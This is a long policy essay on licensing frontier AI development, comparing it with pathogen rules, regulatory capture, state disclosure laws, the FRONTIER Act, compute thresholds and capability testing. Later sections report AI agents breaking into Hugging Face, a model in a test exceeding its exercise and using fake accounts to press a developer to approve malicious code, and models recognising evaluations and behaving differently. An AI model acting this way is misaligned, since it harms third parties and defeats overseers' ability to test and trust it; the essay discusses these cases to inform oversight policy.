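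The distinction between agent and procedure is useful for AI. The biosafety level for anthrax depends on what a laboratory does with it. Similarly, a model that answers customers' questions through a filter may need lighter safeguards than the same model running experiments unsupervised. Since 2024 Anthropic has allowed different safeguards for trusted users and for its own staff. But a thief can put stolen weights to any use, so security should depend on the model itself, while other safeguards should depend on the work it is doing. This is roughly how American biology already works, with select agent rules for possession and biosafety levels for procedures.

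Inspection differs more sharply. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only in some cases, such as when the report covers a model that can automate research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be financially independent of the company, can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Amodei adds that evaluators with access like that of employees have begun working inside the company, which is an improvement, though Anthropic invited them. The draft SL5 standard has the same weakness, because a company's own security chief would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation.

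### Can a company be trusted with its own ladder?

Critics object most to the last row of the table. A company that writes its own levels can lower them when they become inconvenient, and critics can point to Anthropic's record. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, and in May it narrowed ASL-3 just before applying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but nine months later the company made its strictest standards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

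Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons, and some of the reasons are good. It has also admitted to minor breaches of its own rules, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. But it gave up its unconditional commitment mainly because of competition, which does not reduce the danger. NIH had a better reason to relax its recombinant DNA rules, because experiments had suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

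Anthropic's control over definitions also matters. One test for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July, and concedes that the threshold has been hard to pin down. METR's November estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic comes close to that threshold, but the policy leaves Anthropic to judge whether such evidence is enough. Anthropic also judges whether its current delay in training has lasted long enough. Amodei has said that the delay could be extended if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

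Supporters of containment levels reply that this is a reason to put the levels into law. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law does this only in part. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, but it still writes the framework itself and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

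A stronger law would name the abilities that trigger each level and the attackers that a developer must then be able to stop, but let the developer choose its own locks, chips and software. Inspectors could test the developer's security by hiring hackers to try to steal the weights. Anthropic suggests security roughly at SL4 for models that can invent new weapons or automate research. It also says that outside bodies should probably decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough. A law that bound every American developer would remove much of Anthropic's reason for refusing to bind itself, although it would not bind foreign rivals.

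Anthropic's complaint about rigidity is still partly right, because Congress could not have rewritten a definition twice between February and July. An agency could, if the statute let it revise the thresholds after public notice, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. Congress would still have to decide in the statute what happens when a model needs a level of security that nobody can yet provide. If the law required SL5 for models that can automate AI research, and made each company stop work until it reached that level, it would in effect ban such models until at least 2028, even if the SL5 plan stays on schedule.

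## The case against licences and state facilities

Opponents of licences and state facilities expect them to result in many unintended bans, because officials could withhold permission without proving that anything is wrong. Most opponents want some rules, but they argue that requiring prior permission would greatly hinder research and competition while preventing little harm, and that milder laws could provide most of the benefits.

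### A tool with many uses

In 2023 Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, answered the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues with the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. He argued that an official who demanded such a guarantee would have to refuse every model. He therefore wanted the law to regulate how people use models rather than how they develop them.

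*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Spies and the people who defend against them both want this ability. If a regulator had stopped Anthropic from training a model that good at breaking codes, someone less friendly might have found the weakness first.

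Adam Thierer applies a similar argument to the economy in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nobody knows in advance which designs and products will work, so competing firms have to try them to find out. If the government co-owned AI companies, officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. Thierer writes mainly against public ownership, but an office that judged every large training run would make some of the same choices.

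In response to the Sanders–Casar bill, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, said that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside the development of stronger models. This is a good argument against a ban that might last for years, but a weaker one against a licence that a careful company could get, because the licence would only delay the benefits. Sexton (2026) favours compulsory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton agrees that the catastrophes are still theoretical, but says that AI's abilities, especially in hacking, are real.

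Howard's alternative of regulating only use also has a serious gap. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a model may learn to deceive people during training, and that customers would have little chance of detecting this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer was involved. Rules about use can also burden far more people than rules about development. Under a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

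### Outside study and free speech

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that if licensing left only a few models, thousands of products would share the same flaws, and an attack that worked on one might work on all of them. Supporters of open-weight models add that outsiders with their own copies can find faults the developer missed.

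Experience with open-source software gives this some support, but less than its enthusiasts suggest. The Heartbleed flaw sat for two years in free encryption code that much of the web relied on, until researchers reported it in 2014. Website owners could then install a corrected version, but someone who has downloaded a dangerous model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Open study is therefore most useful for models whose faults society can tolerate, and licensing only frontier models would leave those models open.

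Thierer also argues that central control endangers freedom of speech. People now use models to write, search and do research, so an office that approves models could influence what they can ask. This objection has force in constitutional law, and it is also a practical reason to keep approval narrow. It applies much more to a regulator that judges a model's answers than to one that checks whether a thief could copy the weights.

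### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that covers them for their own benefit. American aviation is a standard example. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it never let a new company join the major carriers. The existing airlines fought each application because they had a great deal to lose, while passengers had no reason to attend the hearings because each might have saved only a few dollars.

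Licensing can lead to regulatory capture even without bribery. Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Regulators also get much of their knowledge from the companies, and may come to see problems as the companies do. Some staff will hope to work in the industry later. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works in the company's offices and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, is likely to apply for one eventually.

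Karpf, who studies technology and politics, compares evaluators of this kind to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001. But his complaint is about evaluators whom a company invites, and he argues that bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Karpf criticises Anthropic's proposals, but on this point he is closer to the supporters of licensing than to Thierer.

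The present dispute is unusual because the leading companies are asking for rules that would bind them. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download and alter them.

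In October, Sacks made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier AI, and he predicted that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right about any threshold based on compute alone, since the same training run gets cheaper every year. The remedy is to add a minimum company size, as Anthropic's June proposal did by exempting developers with modest AI revenue and research spending. A bill that dropped this exemption would be much easier to explain as regulatory capture.

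Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, which is a legitimate reason to want a law. Still, a company that sincerely feared its own products would probably give something up without one. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause in September are evidence of sincerity, though the sacrifices were small. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that it has not been strong enough for Anthropic to postpone its sale of shares to the public.

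Anthropic's support for audits and evaluators reveals little about whether its motive is capture or sincere concern, because it already has them and a law would mainly impose the cost on others. Support for rules that burden a company more than its rivals is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one is such a rule, since the company with the strongest model has the most to lose from it. If Anthropic held that lead and its lobbyists still fought to keep the wait in a bill, capture would be a poor explanation. If they let the wait be dropped and kept the paperwork, Sacks's charge of capture would look right. A company's response when officials first block one of its own models would be another sign of its motives.

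Even a sincere company can end up with a law that protects it. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with Baptists, who sincerely wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays, and bootleggers, who made money from the closures. The motives of Amodei and Altman therefore matter less to a legislator than whether the law exempts small firms and gives evaluators pay and legal protection independent of the companies.

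### What the select agent rules cost biology

Opponents can also point to the rules on dangerous pathogens, which already require prior permission. In 2004 and 2005 Sandia National Laboratories surveyed scientists who worked with select agents. More than 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate at home and abroad, and about 40 percent said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, reported complaints about paperwork, tedious sample counts and the cost of security. Registration can also take years.

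Morse's *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (2015) reviews this evidence. Morse worked at the CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first federal controls on pathogen shipments, so he had some stake in the answer. His most striking figures come from a 2010 study by Beatrice Dias and colleagues in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after the 2002 law. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover.

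| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The rules' effect was probably smaller still, because funding for research on both pathogens grew sharply after the 2001 attacks, and the extra projects may have been less productive or slower to yield papers. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research or the high cost of animal experiments at BSL-3 and BSL-4. The adjustment also relies on only one comparison organism.

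Other findings point the opposite way. The yearly number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after the law. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola, and research spread to more institutions, which someone worried about capture would not predict. The spread may not have lasted. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012, compared with 230 institutions in 2024, although changes to the list and to research budgets could explain some of the fall.

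In a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the regulations. Many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. The survey would not have included people who had already left the field over the rules.

Morse concludes that much of the evidence of harm is anecdotal, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya call the evidence that the rules hindered biodefence limited and mixed. The rules probably did some harm, but nobody has measured it well. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman raised the most worrying possibility, that the rules might slow work on vaccines and treatments and so leave the country more vulnerable to the diseases on the list. An AI licence could do similar damage if it kept outside safety researchers away from the most capable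 models. The cost of security would matter less, because a frontier developer can afford it far more easily than a university laboratory funded by grants.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a company because of the company's own characteristics rather than those of a particular model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that legislators can follow company budgets more easily than models, which change too fast to define in a statute. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under a bill that California's governor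 vetoed later that month.

The approach also covers dangers that a regulator could miss by examining models one at a time. A company might fail to guard a training method that a foreign state could use to build its own powerful model. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own a capable agent with little knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them, and the two could be dangerous together.

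Before a catastrophe, a supervisor could inspect the company's security, its hiring and its internal use of models, whether or not a new model was due. Small firms would be exempt, which answers much of Sacks's objection about fixed costs. But the exemption would also cover a small firm that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, until its spending grew.

Supporters of licensing can accept most of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose whom the law should cover but take no position on how strict it should be. Their main comparison is with banking, and an American bank needs a charter before it opens. Congress could use their $1 billion test to decide which companies need a licence.

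### Disclosure laws and lawsuits

California, New York and Illinois have chosen to regulate AI developers through disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says their laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for an American state.

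These laws could give warning before a catastrophe. A report of a small break-in might lead other developers to fix the same weakness, and an employee might disclose that the company had ignored its own framework. Supporters of licensing reply that nobody who receives the warning has the power to stop the work. A reporting deadline is also of limited use if the developer has not noticed the incident, as happened with OpenAI's agents. The fines are small as well. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

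Companies that expected to be held liable for harm would have more reason to test their models before anyone was hurt. The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. But as Shavell points out, no company can pay for a large enough disaster.

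In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested getting round this by charging companies for near misses. Suppose a careless release lets criminals do $50 million of damage to a hospital group, and the court finds that the same carelessness carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The court would add the expected cost of that catastrophe, $1 billion, to the damages, and a large company could pay. But judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of an event that never happened. They would also have no near miss to penalise if the first accident were the catastrophe itself.

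Existing agencies could also do more. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying on old statutes. They compare the practice to piling quick patches onto bad code until nothing works properly, and want Congress to create a new expert agency. That agency would not have to issue licences, but it would have more of the necessary skills than a court.

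### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal alternative is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It bases developers' duties on their size. A developer is covered once it has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the financial tests cover the previous three years. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

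| Developer | Size | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, with access to records at any time |

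Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators needless red tape. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to check whether a developer's safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The government would therefore license the inspectors rather than the AI. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising so far because it does not write technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods.

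If a verifier finds that a half-trained model can evade its developer's control, and judges a catastrophe to be imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the training, the release or the company's own use of the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Disobeying costs up to $10 million a day, and deliberate disobedience is a crime.

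This is a power to stop development before a catastrophe, which the state laws lack. It could also restrain the government, because these orders would become the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could not again use export controls for that purpose, as it did in June. According to Sexton, that action came after another company reported a way round a Claude model's safeguards, and the government never explained why it later lifted the restrictions.

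Sexton mainly objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released to the public, whether to block it. Work continues unless someone finds an imminent danger. Verifiers are also paid by the companies they assess, so a lenient one might attract the most business, and its leniency might go unnoticed for years if catastrophes are rare. Because verifiers are private firms, they would find it harder than a government agency to get access to classified intelligence. Sexton would accept either verifiers or CAISI to judge releases, but in both cases wants CAISI's budget raised from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

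The bill has two further weaknesses. It defines a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks. On that test, a model with $100 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 0.5 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. Most licensing supporters would refuse that gamble. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even though better methods keep reducing the compute needed to produce the same abilities.

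The politics are difficult too. A June draft by the same sponsors would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would still prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress acts first. None of eleven other AI bills or drafts had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that only light rules are likely to survive a presidential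 veto in the next Congress.

If the sponsors try again, they could meet Sexton's main objection by barring very large developers from releasing a model until their verifier has cleared it. That would make the bill a licensing law for the few largest companies, with private firms issuing the permits.

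## Can dangerous AI work be identified before it is done?

A law that requires permission has to tell a developer in advance which work needs it. Biologists have struggled with the same problem for more than a decade. The select agent list works for anthrax because scientists already know what anthrax does to people. No official can list a virus that nobody has made, and the scientist who makes it may not know beforehand how dangerous it will be.

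### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 news emerged that laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. About half the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus hardly ever spread between people. Supporters said the experiments showed which mutations to look for in wild birds. Critics feared that the laboratories had made a pandemic virus. This kind of bird flu was already a select agent, but the American rules on restricted experiments did not mention how easily a virus spreads.

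In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied if scientists could reasonably expect an experiment to make one of these viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

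A rule of this kind depends on someone's prediction, and predictions can be wrong. In 2016 NIH agreed with EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, that the pause did not cover its plan to make hybrid bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, because the hybrids were unlikely to be more dangerous. As a precaution, NIH told the group to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In a later experiment, mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH called the result unexpected and said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. (These viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.)

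In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review of a much narrower set of projects. A project needed review only if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced virus that was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them very ill. The department reviewed only a handful of projects over the next five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office complained that nobody had explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

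A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

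The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It replaces lists of pathogens with seven outcomes, including making a microbe more harmful, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, letting it infect new species, and recreating an extinct microbe. The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the research could also do serious harm to society. If experts see a smaller but "non-trivial" likelihood of such an outcome, a review body examines the proposal and should give its recommendation within 90 days.

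ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this "a single, clear standard", but the policy puts no number on "substantial" or "non-trivial", so two competent virologists could easily disagree about the same proposal. Applicants also make the first judgement, though the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals they declare harmless. Some infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry about the opposite error, that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

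The policy's rule for unexpected results is the part most useful for AI. Research counts as dangerous if it achieves one of the seven outcomes, even if nobody intended or expected it. The scientist must then stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report the result can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The rule limits how long dangerous work continues after someone notices it, though it doesn't identify the work in advance. An AI licence could impose the same duty on a developer whose tests during training produce a surprising result.

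The policy works mainly through federal grants, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take new legislation. Frontier AI developers don't depend on research grants, so enforcement for AI would have to be different.

### Lists and judgement

According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the Federal Select Agent Program handles uncertain, extreme risks poorly because it relies on checklists. Reformers have proposed adding more case-by-case assessment, without success. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not find out why, but suggest that the CDC may have lacked the staff or feared liability if an assessment proved wrong.

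They still think checklists can help. An inspector with a checklist needs less expertise, and even experts forget steps in a complicated task. It is less clear whether checklists make cheating harder. A standard list leaves less room for argument, but a company that knows the list can fix the listed items and ignore everything else. Changing the list often or keeping it secret might solve this.

They advise combining the two methods for AI, as Canada does for pathogens. A regulator could use a checklist for hazards that have known controls, such as theft of the weights, and assess less familiar risks case by case. They warn that experts may disagree so widely about a new model that a risk assessment means little. They would then consider slowing or pausing development, adding independent layers of protection, or spending more on safety research until assessments improve.

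This seems right, but a regulator cannot assess every AI project, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones to look at.

| Trigger | When a regulator could apply it | Dangerous work it could miss | Harmless work it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | An efficient model, or one that learned from a stronger model | A large but unremarkable model |
| Spending or revenue | Before training | A small firm with a better method | Routine work at a large firm |
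| Measured capability | During or after training | A model that testers underestimate | A model that is dangerous only on paper |
| Type of research | Before the work starts | Dangerous research under another name | Safety research that also improves models |

### Training compute

Compute is an attractive measure because a developer has to plan it. The company knows roughly how many operations a large run will take, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. But the amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

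*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose that training a model to be good enough at biology to help a novice make a weapon now takes 10^26 operations. At that rate, the same ability would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore start missing such models almost immediately. Lowering it to 10^25 would help for only about 15 months, the time it takes efficiency to improve tenfold.

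The real decline could be faster or slower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a rate measured on frontier models might overstate how quickly someone with a small budget gains an ability. But even a threefold annual improvement would bring the model in this example below 10^25 in just over two years.

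A regulator who relied only on California's threshold of 10^26 operations could already overlook models that Anthropic itself considers to be at the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

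Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a compute threshold. He expects Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks the company trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

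David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is far too low because leading models use about 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure weakens that argument, since several of its leading models evidently used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. His worry about small start-ups still stands, so the threshold can miss efficient dangerous models while still covering ordinary ones.

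Developers can also get around a compute threshold, for example by training a small model on the answers of a large one. This transfers some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The law would have to specify whether the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total.

Another possible trigger is a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to push the loss below certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss does not reflect the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore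 differ greatly in their ability to break into computers.

### Spending and revenue

Company-based rules, such as a $1 billion spending test, avoid these calculations. But they can only be a first filter, because they identify which companies can afford dangerous work, not which of their projects are dangerous.

Revenue is a worse test than spending, because a company may keep its best model for its own use. The AI start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company like that could spend billions on AI and still escape the duties of a "large" developer, because the bill also requires substantial revenue. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this mistake because meeting either test is enough. Any such law should also add up the spending of related companies, so that a developer can't stay below the spending threshold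 by dividing a project among subsidiaries.

### Testing what a model can do

A law could regulate dangerous abilities directly. Anthropic's draft bill would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Like the gain-of-function policy, the bill defines danger by its expected result. Officials would still need a way to estimate from a model's test scores how many people it might hurt, and they would have no scores until training was under way.

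Passing a test shows that a model has the ability tested, but a model that fails may only have needed better instructions or more time. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still concluded, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The full title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

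It is harder still to test whether a model would use its abilities against its developer's wishes. Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

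This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers' reasoning matters more to a regulator than their verdict. If the models were safe because they were weak, the same evidence would give little reassurance about a stronger model, and a regulator might get no warning when models stopped being safe.

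### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. An AI model could also behave differently during a test, even if nobody had programmed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

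This question complicated a 2026 investigation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models had improved or had realised they were being tested.

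That disagreement would matter a great deal to a licensing office, which could approve the models with more confidence if training had improved them. If the models had instead recognised the test, their good behaviour would be weak evidence of what they would do for customers.

More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they can be dangerous. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which is partly why the model could reach real people. AISI no longer does this as standard practice. Cutting the connection protects the public but gives the model a clue that the situation is artificial.

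Even after a test, developers can overlook what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests found only three of the four break-ins by Claude models. The search had missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't discover the fourth break-in, from January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

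Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several of these weaknesses among its limitations. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, might recognise tests more often, or might change suddenly as they get larger. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

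Capability tests are most reliable at finding abilities that a model readily displays. A regulator could reasonably stop a model that had broken into a well-defended network, but it would be much less reasonable to treat a failure to find dangerous abilities as proof of safety.

### The type of research

Officials could instead require permission for a kind of research, whatever its size. Recursive self-improvement is the leading candidate, because it could make models more capable faster than anyone can test them. One advantage over a compute threshold is that this trigger would cover a small experiment that found a much better training method.

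The boundary around dangerous AI work is vague. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to limit the share of their computing power that goes to making models more capable, but they concede that this work is hard to define crisply. A program that finds errors in training code, for example, could make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities toward the limit, even if it also improves safety. This would stop companies from evading the limit by labelling capabilities work as safety work, but it would also discourage some useful safety research.

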